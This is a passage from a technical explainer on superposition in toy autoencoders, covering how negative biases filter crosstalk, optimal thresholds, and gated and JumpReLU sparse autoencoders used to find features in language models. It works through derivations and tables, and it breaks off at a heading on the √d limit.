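Some error is unavoidable when two features have opposed directions. An input with A at 0.3 and no B has the same h as an input with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, because the extra 0.3 of each cancels, so no readout can give the right answer for both. When A and B were both present, the restored bias left an average squared error of 0.375 for B, only slightly lower than the error from outputting zero.

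### When training can change the encoder

A fixed encoder necessarily preserves B's direction, so Samanta and colleagues repeated the suppression in the 30 models while letting the encoder change too. When the encoder trained at the same rate as the decoder, restoring the bias had no effect. The AUROC was 0.501, compared with 0.820 for the fixed encoder. The length of B's direction had fallen from 0.2 to 0.0023, so almost no signal remained for a lower threshold to let through.

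A small trace of B remained in h, but it was too weak to survive modest noise. The researchers trained separate classifiers to detect B from h. The AUROC of a linear classifier fell from 0.867 to 0.511, but that of a classifier built from decision trees fell only from 0.931 to 0.722. Adding random noise with a tenth of the original typical size of h lowered the decision-tree classifier's AUROC to 0.502.

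Crosstalk explains most of this loss. Even when B's output is silent, its direction overlaps with the readouts of other features and disturbs them. To isolate this effect, the researchers started from the silenced models and trained them with a loss that covered only the other 15 outputs. B's direction still shrank to a length of 0.0025. When they repeated this with B absent from every input, its direction kept its full length of 0.2.

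Samanta and colleagues also derive this pressure mathematically for a simplified case in which B is independent of the other features and does not affect which ReLUs are active. B then adds an error to the other outputs that grows with the square of the length of B's direction. Shortening the direction reduces this error unless none of the other readouts overlap with it.

If a feature has a working output, its direction also reduces the feature's own reconstruction error, which can help offset this drawback. In a control group, the researchers trained the encoder on reconstruction alone, with no penalty on B. The average length of B's direction rose from 0.2 to 0.34, although it varied widely between models, and a linear classifier could still detect B with an AUROC of 0.784.

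## Which bias gives the smallest error?

A bias close to zero lets crosstalk through, and a strongly negative one zeroes out genuine activations, so the total error is smallest in between. The best bias depends on how large the crosstalk is, how rare the features are, and whether we count wrong detections or measure how far the outputs are from the true activations.

### Counting false positives and misses

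Suppose that features are either 0 or 1, the gain is 1, and crosstalk follows a bell curve with typical size σ. The scores of absent features then scatter around 0, and those of present features scatter equally widely around 1. An absent feature causes a false positive if its score is above the threshold θ, and a present feature causes a miss if its score is below θ. If each feature is present with probability p, the expected number of errors per feature is

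(1 − p)·Q(θ/σ) + p·Q((1 − θ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number lies more than z standard deviations above its mean.

Raising θ slightly turns false positives just above the threshold into correct zeros, but it also turns correct detections there into misses. The number of errors stops falling when the two are equally common:

(1 − p)·exp(−θ²/2σ²) = p·exp(−(1 − θ)²/2σ²)

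Taking logarithms and solving for θ gives

θ = ½ + σ² ln((1 − p)/p)

The best threshold is therefore halfway between 0 and 1 only if features are present half the time. For rarer features it is higher, especially when crosstalk is large. The bias formula of Ivanitskiy and colleagues uses the halfway threshold however rare the features are.

For example, with 1,000 features in 250 dimensions and ten active, p = 0.01 and σ = √(10/250) = 0.2. The adjustment is 0.04 × ln 99, or 0.184, so the best threshold is 0.684. The figures below come from the formulas above, not from measurements of a trained network.

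| Threshold | False positives per input | Misses per input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 22.5 | 0.01 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 0.06 | 6.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.684 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

At a threshold of 0.5, every feature has the same 0.6% chance of being wrong, whether it is present or absent. But there are 990 absent features and only ten present ones, so almost all the errors are false positives. Raising the threshold to 0.684 prevents nearly six false positives on average and adds about half a miss.

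This assumes that a miss and a false positive are equally bad. If a miss is c times as bad, the logarithm becomes ln((1 − p)/(cp)), which lowers the threshold. With c = 99, the best threshold in this example is back at 0.5.

The bias is also the same for every input, although some inputs have more active features than others. If we keep the threshold at 0.684 and change only the number of active features, the errors change a lot:

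| Active features | Typical crosstalk | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14 | under 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 2.6 |

If features activate independently, only about one input in 300 has 20 or more active. Correlated features make such inputs more common. Guo and colleagues trained autoencoders on datasets that all averaged 20 active features per input but differed in the variance of that count. In networks wide enough to represent every feature, the loss at first rose roughly in proportion to the variance.

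A threshold that is good for detecting a feature can be poor for recovering the size of its activation. With a threshold of 0.684, a present feature that receives no crosstalk outputs 0.316 instead of 1. Multiplying the outputs by 3.16 would correct this but also turn typical crosstalk of 0.2 on a present feature into an error of 0.63.

### Squared error in the pentagon

The toy autoencoder trains on squared error, which takes the sizes of the outputs into account. The pentagon is small enough to calculate this error exactly. Suppose one feature is active, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a gain of 1 and a threshold between 0 and 0.309, the average squared error is

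θ² − 0.67θ³ + 2.16(0.309 − θ)³

The θ² and θ³ terms give the error on the active feature, and the remaining term gives the error from its two neighbours. The sum is smallest at θ = 0.125. The table compares this value with no bias and with silencing the neighbours completely. These three rows are again an illustrative calculation. The last row uses the gain and bias that Chen and colleagues derived by adjusting both.

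| Gain | Bias | Error on the active feature | Error from false positives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| 1.447 | −0.447 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 1 | −0.125 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| 1.370 | −0.282 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.016 |

The mildest negative bias has the smallest error of the three calculated here, even though it lets some crosstalk through. The neighbours output zero only while the active feature is below 0.40, and each outputs 0.184 when the active feature is at full strength.

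A threshold that removes all the crosstalk is higher than the best one, because small errors contribute very little once squared. With a gain of 1, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.01 reduces the error from false positives by 0.0060 and adds only 0.0001 on the active feature. Raising it from 0.299 to 0.309 removes the last of the crosstalk, which contributed about 0.000002, and adds 0.0042 on the active feature. The total error is smallest where a further small increase in the threshold would add as much error on the active feature as it removes from false positives.

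Adjusting the gain together with the bias, as in the last row, reduces the error further.

Making features rarer does not change the best bias in this example. Empty inputs cause no error when the bias is negative, so all the error comes from inputs with one active feature, and a smaller p only makes those inputs less frequent. Rarity does affect the best bias in larger networks, where many features contribute to the crosstalk and absent features vastly outnumber present ones.

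### Three numbers that determine the loss

Cowsik and colleagues worked out the loss for large autoencoders in which all features are equally frequent and equally important. Because the gains, the biases and the spread of the crosstalk were nearly the same for every feature in their trained networks, they could write the output for any feature of strength x as

ReLU(a(x + ν) + b)

where ν is the crosstalk divided by the gain. Any average crosstalk can be absorbed into the bias, so ν has an average of zero and a typical size σ. The average squared error per feature is

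L = (1 − p)·L_off + p·L_on

The two parts are the errors for an absent feature and for an active feature of strength u:

L_off = average of ReLU(aν + b)²

L_on = average of (u − ReLU(a(u + ν) + b))²

The loss therefore depends on the network's weights only through a, b and σ. Training can set the gain and bias freely, but there is a limit to how small it can make the crosstalk:

σ² ≥ (p/3 − p²/4)·(n/d − 1)

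The factor p/3 − p²/4 is the variance of one feature's activation, and n/d − 1 is the smallest possible average, over all features, of the sum of a feature's squared overlaps with the others. When the data is sparse and n is much larger than d, the square root of the product of these two factors is nearly equal to the earlier estimate for random directions, √(k/3d).

To test whether these three numbers are enough, the researchers built weights by hand instead of training them. They started from a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of +1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular, and used d of its rows to construct overlaps that reach the lower limit on σ. They then adjusted only a and b. The resulting overlaps form a repeating pattern, while those in trained networks look random. Both kinds of network had essentially the same loss over a range of widths, so training gained no noticeable advantage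 from the details of individual overlaps.

### Why absent features dominate the error

With a gain of 1 and no bias, the ReLU removes the negative half of the crosstalk on absent features, so L_off is σ²/2. Almost all of the crosstalk on active features passes through, so L_on is close to σ². An absent feature has about half the average error of an active one, but there are far more absent features. At p = 4.5%, absent features contribute about 0.48σ² to the loss per feature, compared with 0.045σ² from active features. At p = 1%, they contribute about 50 times as much as active features.

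The network can reduce L_off with a more negative bias or a smaller gain, but both distort genuine activations, so the best choice depends on how much crosstalk there is.

When σ is small, a slightly negative bias is enough, and the gain stays near 1. When there are very few dimensions for the number of features, σ is large and crosstalk is much stronger than any signal. The best gain then falls towards zero in proportion to p/σ. Apart from a correction of order p², the loss per feature approaches p/3, the loss from outputting zero on every input.

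A narrow network can leave some features almost unrepresented, as in the narrower models of Guo and colleagues. Dropping a feature removes its crosstalk from all the other outputs, so the represented features need less filtering. In Guo and colleagues' models with 10,000 features and about 50 active at a time, all features had directions once the width reached about 350. A single gain and bias describes those wider networks well, but it doesn't capture the difference between represented and nearly unrepresented features in the narrower ones.

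### The gain and bias that training found

In Cowsik and colleagues' 512-feature network, the gains are close to 1.29 and the biases are close to −0.18, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 across features.

As calculated earlier, a feature without crosstalk then outputs zero for activations up to 0.14 and the exact value at 0.62. If activations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the output is therefore zero in 14% of active cases, too small in 48% and too large in 38%.

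The gain keeps this distortion small. Without crosstalk, the average squared error on an active feature is 0.0056. A gain of 1 with the same bias would give 0.0285, about five times as much.

A short calculation shows why the gain should be near 1.29. If few activations fall below the threshold, the filter changes x to ax − θ, which is an error of (a − 1)x − θ. The average square of this error is smallest when

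a − 1 = θ × (average of x)/(average of x²)

For activations spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average activation is 1/2 and the average squared activation is 1/3, so the best gain is about 1 + 1.5θ. With a threshold of 0.18, this gives 1.27, close to the trained value. The estimate is less accurate when the threshold is high enough to clip many activations. For the pentagon of Chen and colleagues, which has a threshold of 0.282, the formula gives 1.42 instead of 1.370.

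With the gain set this way, the distortion adds an average squared error of θ²/4 for each active feature, compared with θ² at a gain of 1. Because the larger gain reduces the error from shrinkage, the network can use a higher threshold.

### Rarer features need more filtering

We can now calculate how far the threshold should exceed typical crosstalk. Write θ = βσ, so that β is the threshold in multiples of the crosstalk size. When σ is small and the gain is near its best value, the loss per feature is about

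σ²·[(1 − p)·G(β) + p·(1 + β²/4)]

Here σ²G(β) is the average squared output of an absent feature. For a bell curve,

G(β) = (1 + β²)·Q(β) − β·φ(β)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at β. G falls from 0.5 at β = 0 to 0.0058 at β = 2. On the active side, the 1 is the crosstalk that passes through with the signal, and β²/4 is the distortion that remains after adjusting the gain. Guo and colleagues derived a loss of this form, with activations between 0 and 2. The scale of the activations doesn't change the factor of one quarter.

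Solving numerically for the best β gives the following values. The last column compares the error with that of a network with a gain of 1 and no bias.

| Chance that a feature is active | Best threshold | Value of √(2 ln(1/p)) | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4σ | 2.1 | about 1/3 |
| 1% | 2.2σ | 3.0 | about 1/20 |
| 0.1% | 2.8σ | 3.7 | about 1/150 |
| 0.01% | 3.4σ | 4.3 | about 1/1,200 |

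As features become rarer, the best threshold rises slowly, but its benefit grows quickly. Without a bias, each absent feature adds an error of about σ²/2, however rare the features are. The best bias removes nearly all of this error, and the remainder is roughly proportional to p.

The third column uses a formula that Guo and colleagues obtain for the limit of very rare features. Even at p = 0.01%, its value is about a quarter too high. At p = 1%, using it instead of the best threshold would increase the error by about a third, because the extra shrinkage outweighs the crosstalk removed. The formula is more useful for showing how the bias grows than for setting its exact value.

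Cowsik and colleagues reached the same kind of growth by bounding the error. With a gain of 1, L_off is at most (σ²/2)·exp(−b²/2σ²). To keep absent features from dominating, this exponential has to shrink about as fast as p, so the bias must be around σ√(ln(1/p)) in size, up to a constant factor. L_on then grows roughly with b², and multiplying it by p gives a total loss of order

σ²·p·ln(1/p)

In a network of fixed size, σ² is itself proportional to p, so the loss falls almost as fast as p² when features become rarer. The loss of a network that drops every feature falls only in proportion to p.

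The limiting formula is closely related to Donoho's threshold of σ√(2 ln n), which keeps all n disturbances below the cut-off with high probability. The two are equal when p = 1/n, where an average of one feature is active per input. When more features are active, the limiting formula gives a lower threshold, because minimizing squared error allows some false positives in return for less shrinkage.

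After this filtering, most of the remaining error is in the estimated strengths of active features. At p = 1% and the best threshold, false positives account for about 14% of the loss, crosstalk on active features for 40%, and distortion from the filter for 46%. Cowsik and colleagues likewise conclude that the main difficulty is recovering the features' strengths, not identifying which features are present. They also show that replacing the ReLU with another function of each score could improve the loss by at most a constant factor.

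### Does the bias become more negative with sparsity?

The best bias moves closer to zero as the data gets sparser, even though the threshold rises relative to the crosstalk. The threshold is βσ, and rarer features produce less crosstalk. In a network with fixed n and d, σ falls roughly with the square root of p, while β rises much more slowly.

For example, with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, lowering p from 1% to 0.1% reduces the typical crosstalk from 0.17 to 0.055. Under the approximation above, the best bias is about −0.37 at p = 1% and −0.15 at p = 0.1%. Widening the network with p = 0.1% to 2,000 dimensions would reduce the crosstalk by a third and bring the best bias to about −0.10.

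This seems to conflict with results from the small autoencoders of Elhage and colleagues, in which negative biases appeared as the data became sparser. But the geometry of those networks was also changing, and positive overlaps appeared only once the data was sparse. The calculation above instead starts from a network that already represents all its features in superposition.

It also requires enough active features for the crosstalk to follow a bell curve. If there is usually at most one active feature, the crosstalk is a single overlap multiplied by one activation. Making features even rarer then doesn't change the best bias, as in the pentagon.

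### Learned biases in recent toy models

Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe the learned biases in earlier toy models as roughly the same small negative number for every feature. Recent studies confirm that the values cluster, but give more detail about the loss than about how the bias changes.

Guo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on the bias. They plotted learned biases against width for 10,000 features with about 50 active, and also trained a version in which all feature directions must have the same length. Once the ordinary network was wide enough to represent every feature, its gains and biases were very close to those of the constrained version. In their theory, the bias is −βσ to a first approximation, so it should move towards zero as the network widens, roughly in proportion to 1/√d when n is much larger than d.

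One set of models had 10,000 features that differed in frequency. Ten were active on average, and the most frequent feature was active about five times as often as the average one. More frequent features had shorter directions and biases closer to zero at every width tested. The theory predicted both changes but overestimated their size.

Frequent features need less filtering partly because their directions overlap less with those of other features, so they receive less crosstalk. A higher p also makes misses more common relative to false positives, which lowers the best threshold even if the crosstalk stays the same.

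An average over all biases would be misleading in narrow networks. Guo and colleagues found that features without a direction usually ended training stuck at negative biases, and these are unrelated to the best level for filtering. With 50 of 10,000 features active, a stuck bias adds only about 0.4% to the error from leaving the feature out.

Training can also adapt the crosstalk to the filter. In the version with equal lengths, the spread of the overlaps was already as small as possible, but the shape of the crosstalk distribution could still change. In wider networks, large positive values were less common than in a bell curve with the same spread, and the distribution leaned towards negative values, which the ReLU removes. Less crosstalk then passes the threshold, so calculations based on a bell curve slightly overestimate the loss. The difference disappears when there are many more features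 than dimensions.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a toy model with a learned bias and features of different frequencies. When the network represented nearly all its features in superposition, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/d, where d is the width, for a wide range of frequency patterns. They found that the ReLU and the bias do not affect this scaling. This fits the loss formula above, in which σ² falls as 1/d and the bias changes only the factor in brackets. At p = 1%, the best bias makes that factor about 20 times smaller, but doubling the width still halves the loss.

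The bias may matter more for how quickly a network learns. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fixed random feature directions and trained a smaller matrix between the encoding and decoding steps, together with an output bias. Midway through training, the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, regardless of how frequent the features were. Versions without the ReLU and bias did not account for that rate. The experiment adds the ReLU and bias together, so it doesn't separate their effects.

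All these models use activations that are never negative, which is why shifting every score downwards can help. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, analyse activations that are symmetric around zero, and they leave out the bias. A constant shift would treat positive and negative activations differently, although both are equally likely in their data. Their decoder instead raises each score to an odd power. Cubing, for example, turns crosstalk of 0.1 into 0.001 and −0.1 into −0.001, while scores of 1 and −1 stay the same.

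## Can crosstalk be cut without shrinking strong activations?

A negative bias shrinks strong activations because ReLU(s − θ) not only removes scores s below the threshold θ but also subtracts θ from every score above it. If the amount subtracted is set separately from the threshold, it can be zero, and strong scores can pass unchanged. In 2024, researchers built this separation into sparse autoencoders, which they use to look for features inside language models.

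### Soft and hard thresholds

A *hard threshold* uses θ only for the decision. Scores above θ pass at full size, and all others give zero. Here are three scores under both rules, with θ = 0.3 and a gain of 1:

| Score | Soft threshold | Hard threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The hard threshold separates signal from crosstalk no better than the soft one, because both set the same scores to zero. If the score of 0.2 comes from a weak but genuine activation, both set it to zero anyway. If the score of 0.5 is pure crosstalk, both produce a false positive, with a squared error of 0.25 for the hard threshold and 0.04 for the soft one. When typical crosstalk is 0.1, only 0.13% of absent features pass a threshold of 0.3, but their average squared error is about 70 times as large with the hard threshold.

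A larger gain can restore the size of strong outputs after a soft threshold, but it also stretches the differences between them. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a feature whose scores centre on 0 with a spread of 1 when it is absent, and on 2 with a spread of 0.5 when it is present. A threshold of 0 lets through half of the absent cases. A threshold of 1 lets through only 16% of them and misses 2% of the present cases. If that threshold is soft, it also subtracts 1 from every score it lets through, so 2 becomes 1. Doubling the outputs restores the 2, but a score that started at 1.5 ends up at 1, and one that started at 2.5 ends up at 3. A hard threshold at 1 makes the same detections and leaves all three scores unchanged.

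### Shrinkage without a bias

A *sparse autoencoder* takes a language model's activation vector h and tries to rewrite it as a sum of a few features from a much longer list. The standard version computes

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

where f holds the strengths of the features and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions. The toy autoencoder compresses known features into fewer dimensions, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts from the compressed vector and has to find the features. Its encoder faces the same crosstalk, because the directions overlap.

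Accurate reconstruction alone doesn't make f sparse, so the standard training loss adds a penalty on the total activation, called an *L1 penalty*:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. Training also fixes the length of each feature direction at 1, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making every activation tiny and every direction long.

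This penalty shrinks outputs even without a negative bias, as Fan and Li described. If h contains one feature at strength g, the loss is smallest when the network outputs g − λ/2. With g = 1 and λ = 1, that output is 0.5, although the network could reconstruct h perfectly. An encoder without a bias can't subtract a constant, but it can reduce its weights. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.2, the loss is smallest when the network multiplies every strength by 0.85, which makes all outputs 15% too small without cutting off any activation.

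Shrinkage from a negative bias and shrinkage from an L1 penalty need different repairs. In the toy autoencoder, nothing penalizes large outputs, so training can offset the bias with a larger gain. Under an L1 penalty, a larger gain also increases the penalty. Replacing the soft threshold with a hard one wouldn't solve this, because the penalty would still push outputs down.

### A separate gate

The *gated* sparse autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues addresses both causes. For each feature, the encoder first computes a single score s, the dot product of h (minus the decoder's bias) with an encoder direction. It then uses s twice:

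gate: open if s + g > 0

strength: ReLU(a·s + b)

The output is the strength if the gate is open and zero if it is closed. Each feature has its own learned g, a and b. With a = 1 and g = −0.3, setting b to −0.3 gives the soft threshold in the table, and setting it to 0 gives the hard one. Setting b to −0.1 gives outputs of 0, 0.4 and 0.9, so the design also covers thresholds between soft and hard. The design adds only two numbers per feature to a standard sparse autoencoder because the two steps share the encoder direction.

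A gate is harder to train than a ReLU. It is either open or closed, so a tiny change in g usually changes nothing, and the reconstruction error gives g no training signal. The researchers therefore use a loss with three terms:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ ReLU(s + g) + ‖h − ĥ_gate‖²

The middle term is the L1 penalty, applied to the gate's scores instead of the reported strengths. On its own it would push every gate shut. The last term prevents this by requiring the gate's positive scores, used as if they were strengths, to reconstruct h as well. This second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so the penalized scores don't influence the feature directions that the decoder learns. The penalty still shrinks the gate's scores, but a and b can restore the reported strength.

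### What the gate gained in 2024

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the design on three language models, the largest of which was Google's Gemma-7B. To measure how much information a reconstruction keeps, they put ĥ in place of h inside the language model and recorded how much worse it predicted text. On this scale, a perfect reconstruction recovers 100% of the loss and a vector of zeros recovers 0%. Training a gated autoencoder takes up to 50% more computation, so they gave the standard one 50% more features. Two of the autoencoders they trained on the output of layer 20 recovered almost exactly the same amount:

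| | Standard | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Features available | 196,608 | 131,072 |
| Average number active | 27.8 | 12.3 |
| Loss recovered | 97.15% | 97.14% |
| Relative size of reconstruction | 0.879 | 0.997 |

The gated version needed fewer than half as many active features. The last row shows shrinkage, where 1 means none and 0.879 means the reconstructions are about 12% too small. At the same layer, the standard autoencoder with the heaviest penalty scored 0.773. Some standard runs had values near or above 1, but in most of these, few features ever became active.

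The 97% recovery makes both reconstructions look better than they are, because it is measured against substituting a vector of zeros, which greatly increases the prediction loss. The original model's loss was 2.54, and it rose to 3.03 with either reconstruction.

Removing shrinkage accounts for only a small part of the gated autoencoder's improvement over the standard one. On a one-layer language model, the researchers froze a trained standard autoencoder and learned a new scale and shift for each feature's strength. This removed the shrinkage and helped a little, but the autoencoder still performed much worse than the gated version. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from learning better directions. Performance fell when they let the gate's extra reconstruction also train the decoder, which supports that explanation.

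They also acknowledge that discarding the many weak activations in a standard autoencoder after training might close some of the gap with little extra work. In a blind comparison, human raters found the two kinds of features about equally easy to interpret.

### Training a threshold through a jump

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) later replaced the gate with a hard threshold. Its activation function, *JumpReLU*, returns its input if that exceeds θ and zero otherwise, and each feature learns its own positive θ. The encoder also keeps its ordinary bias, so the bias and the threshold can take different values.

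They also replaced the L1 penalty with a count of active features, known as the *L0* penalty:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(number of active features)

An active feature adds λ to the loss whether its strength is 0.4 or 4, so reporting a smaller strength saves nothing.

The difficulty is that neither the output nor the count changes smoothly with θ. For scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, moving θ from 0.30 to 0.31 has no effect at all, and a training method that follows slopes finds a slope of zero. Over a million inputs, however, some scores do fall between 0.30 and 0.31. The *average* loss therefore changes gradually as θ moves, and its slope is

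(average of I − λ) × (density of scores at θ)

where I = 2θ·v·(h − ĥ), v is the feature's direction in the decoder, and the average covers only inputs whose score is at the threshold. I is the reconstruction error that a slightly higher threshold would add by dropping the feature from such an input, and λ is the penalty it would save. If I averages more than λ, training lowers the threshold. If it averages less, training raises it.

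We can solve for the threshold if there is no crosstalk and the network reconstructs everything else correctly. Dropping an activation of size θ then adds θ² to the squared error and removes a penalty of λ. These balance at θ = √λ, so λ = 0.09 gives a threshold of 0.3. Dropping an activation that is pure crosstalk instead reduces the error by θ². If 80% of the activations at the threshold are genuine and 20% are pure crosstalk, dropping one adds an average of 0.8θ² − 0.2θ² = 0.6θ² to the error, and the threshold rises to 0.39.

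To estimate the slope during training, the researchers sum I − λ over the batch inputs whose scores fall in a narrow window around θ. They divide the sum by the window's width and by the number of inputs in the whole batch, so the estimate also reflects how many scores lie near θ. They keep the real jump when computing outputs and substitute an artificial slope inside the window when computing updates, a technique called a *straight-through estimator*. A window that is too narrow contains few scores and gives noisy estimates, while one that is too wide includes scores that carry little information about the threshold. They used a width of 0.001, after scaling the model's activation vectors to an average squared length of 1.

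The researchers compared JumpReLU with gated autoencoders and with *TopK* ones, which keep a fixed number of the highest scores on each input. All had about 131,000 features and read activations from three layers of Gemma 2 9B. With the same average number of active features, JumpReLU disturbed the model's predictions less than the gated version did, and as little as TopK or slightly less. They call it a mild improvement over existing methods. However, JumpReLU had more features that were active on over 10% of tokens than the gated version did. Such features tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the total.

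### Aiming for a chosen number of active features

The penalty λ controls sparsity only indirectly, so a user has to try several values to get, say, 50 active features per input. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore also tried a penalty on the distance from a target:

λ·(number of active features / target − 1)²

On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the trained thresholds gave averages close to the chosen targets.

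Learned thresholds are less dependable when the scores are noisy. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes experiments with the same kind of penalty, a target of 256 active features, and random noise added to the scores before the threshold. In the two noisiest settings, only 122 and 203 features were active on average, because the noise pushed scores below the threshold faster than training could lower the threshold. At another noise level, the average was 30% above the target. TopK avoids this problem because it fixes the number of active features.

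These misses also make it harder to compare methods. An autoencoder with 122 active features reconstructs worse than one with 270, regardless of which features are active. The researchers therefore compared JumpReLU runs only when the average number of active features was between 240 and 320. Among those runs, reconstruction quality did not depend on how consistently the noisy threshold selected the same features.

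Other parts of training are sensitive too, not just thresholds. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), Chen, Sheen and colleagues describe existing methods as often unstable and sensitive to settings the user must choose in advance.

### A limit on what any threshold can gain

Cowsik and colleagues argue that, in the toy autoencoder, changing the activation function can help by at most a constant factor. Their claim covers every function that acts on each score separately, and also rules that only select which scores to keep, such as TopK. They include gating among the changes that leave the main problem unsolved.

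The argument favors the decoder by assuming that it is given the exact set of active features and never produces a false positive. It must still estimate a feature's strength u from only the sum y = u + ν, where ν is the crosstalk. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is the mean of all strengths that could have produced y, weighted by their probabilities given y. Any remaining error comes from the spread of those strengths.

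If crosstalk follows a bell curve of typical size σ and y isn't close to 0 or 1, the possible strengths are spread around y by about σ. No function of y can distinguish them, so the squared error on an active feature is at least some constant times σ². Since a share p of features is active, the loss per feature is at least of order

p·σ²

A ReLU with a well-chosen bias reaches p·σ²·ln(1/p) up to a constant. This differs from p·σ² by a factor of ln(1/p), which grows slowly as features become rarer, so the proven result is slightly weaker than the "constant factor" claimed in the paper's abstract. In the main text, the researchers state the result up to logarithmic factors.

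We can estimate the size of this gap for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, with ten active on average at strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. Typical crosstalk is then 0.055. These figures are calculated for bell-curve crosstalk, with the best threshold for each rule:

| Readout | Squared error per input |
|---|---|
| ReLU, gain 1, no bias | 15 |
| Soft threshold with its best gain | 0.12 |
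| Hard threshold | 0.08 |
| Lower limit for any function of one score | about 0.03 |

The negative bias has already removed more than 99% of the error. The hard threshold removes a third of what is left, and no function of a single score could reduce the soft threshold's error by much more than a factor of four. The hard threshold also must be higher, because crosstalk that passes it keeps its full size. It zeroes scores up to 0.23, whereas the soft threshold, with its larger gain, zeroes scores up to about 0.16. The hard threshold therefore misses more weak activations, and these misses cause about half of its error.

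### When the limit does not apply

The argument assumes that all features are equally frequent and independent, and that crosstalk is bell-shaped noise unrelated to the feature's strength. It also uses squared error as its measure of success and requires feature strengths to vary continuously. If every feature were either 0 or 1, a decoder given the set of active features would have nothing left to estimate, and the lower limit would be zero.

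Sparse autoencoders for language models don't meet these assumptions exactly, and they must also learn the feature directions. The limit therefore doesn't rule out the improvement from 27.8 to 12.3 active features on Gemma-7B, which is a constant-factor gain anyway. Cowsik and colleagues point to published comparisons in which the error of different sparse autoencoders fell at similar rates as they grew, and the designs differed mainly by a constant factor.

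A decoder that searches through all the scores together can also avoid the limit. *Compressed sensing*, the study of how to recover sparse data from few measurements, relies on such searches. Under suitable conditions, they recover every strength exactly, which no threshold on separate scores can do.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried such a search on language models, keeping the feature directions of trained autoencoders but replacing the encoder with a greedy algorithm that adds features one at a time to improve the reconstruction. They treated its results as a practical upper limit on what an encoder could achieve with those directions. The gated encoder came closer to that limit than the standard one, and correcting the standard encoder's shrinkage didn't fully eliminate the difference.

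A better reconstruction may not be a better account of the language model. The model's next layer processes h with simple operations and cannot run a long search, so some researchers argue that the model is unlikely to use features that only a search can find. Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider this an important open question but did not test it.

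## How many features can be active before no threshold separates signal from crosstalk?

A bias gives each feature a single cut-off, so it works only if the feature always scores higher when present than when absent. In the pentagon, this condition fails with only two active features, because a threshold low enough to detect features 1 and 3 together (0.191 each) also lets through the absent feature 2 (0.618).

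Pairs of neighbouring features cause no trouble. If features 1 and 2 are active, each scores 1.309 and no absent feature scores above −0.5. A threshold of 0.309 therefore identifies any feature that is active alone and all five neighbouring pairs, but it fails on the five non-neighbouring pairs. The limit on the number of active features depends on whether the threshold must work for every possible set of them or only for most sets, and in large networks these two limits are very different.

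### When one bias works for every input

Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact condition for the stricter requirement, assuming that every activation is 0 or 1 and that at most k features are active at once. Here aᵢ is the gain of feature i.

If feature i is absent, its score is highest when the active features are the k with the largest positive overlaps with it. Call the sum of these overlaps Pᵢ(k). If feature i is present, at most k − 1 others can be active, and its score is lowest when those are the ones with the most negative overlaps. Call the total size of these overlaps Nᵢ(k − 1). The lowest score is then aᵢ − Nᵢ(k − 1), and the threshold has to lie between the two extremes:

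Pᵢ(k) ≤ θᵢ < aᵢ − Nᵢ(k − 1)

Such a threshold exists exactly when

Pᵢ(k) + Nᵢ(k − 1) < aᵢ

If this holds for every feature, setting each bias to −Pᵢ(k) gives the right set of active features on every input. If it fails for some feature, no bias can be right for that feature on every input, because the feature's score on some input without it is at least as high as its score on some input with it.

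In the pentagon, the left-hand side is 0.309 for k = 1, well below the gain of 1. For k = 2 it is 0.618 + 0.809 = 1.427, so the pentagon can handle only one active feature. Three directions 120° apart, also in two dimensions, can handle two. They have no positive overlaps, so the left-hand side is ½ for two active features and reaches 1 only for three.

Checking the condition for a given network only requires sorting each feature's overlaps. Ivanitskiy and colleagues contrast this with compressed sensing, where the corresponding condition is hard to verify for a given matrix.

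They also show that the signs of the overlaps change the limit by at most about a factor of two. Let K be the largest k for which no k − 1 overlaps with a feature have absolute values that sum to its gain or more. The true limit is at most K and at least K/2, rounded down. It equals K when no overlap is positive, as with the three directions at 120°.

### Three active features out of fifty

In the earlier example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7, and each feature has plenty of both. The condition becomes

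k/7 + (k − 1)/7 < 1

which holds up to k = 3. With four active features, an absent feature can score 4/7, and so can a present one whose overlaps with the other three are all negative. The guarantee therefore covers three active features, even though the network correctly identified six on the input plotted earlier.

The threshold of 6/7 used for that input does not satisfy the guarantee even for two active features. If their overlap is negative, both score exactly 6/7, and the filter removes both. To guarantee separation with three active features, the threshold must be at least 3/7 and less than 5/7.

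In this small example, failures are also common when the number of active features is just above the guaranteed limit. With four active features and a threshold of 4/7, there are no false positives, but a random input has about 0.7 misses on average.

### A limit of about √d

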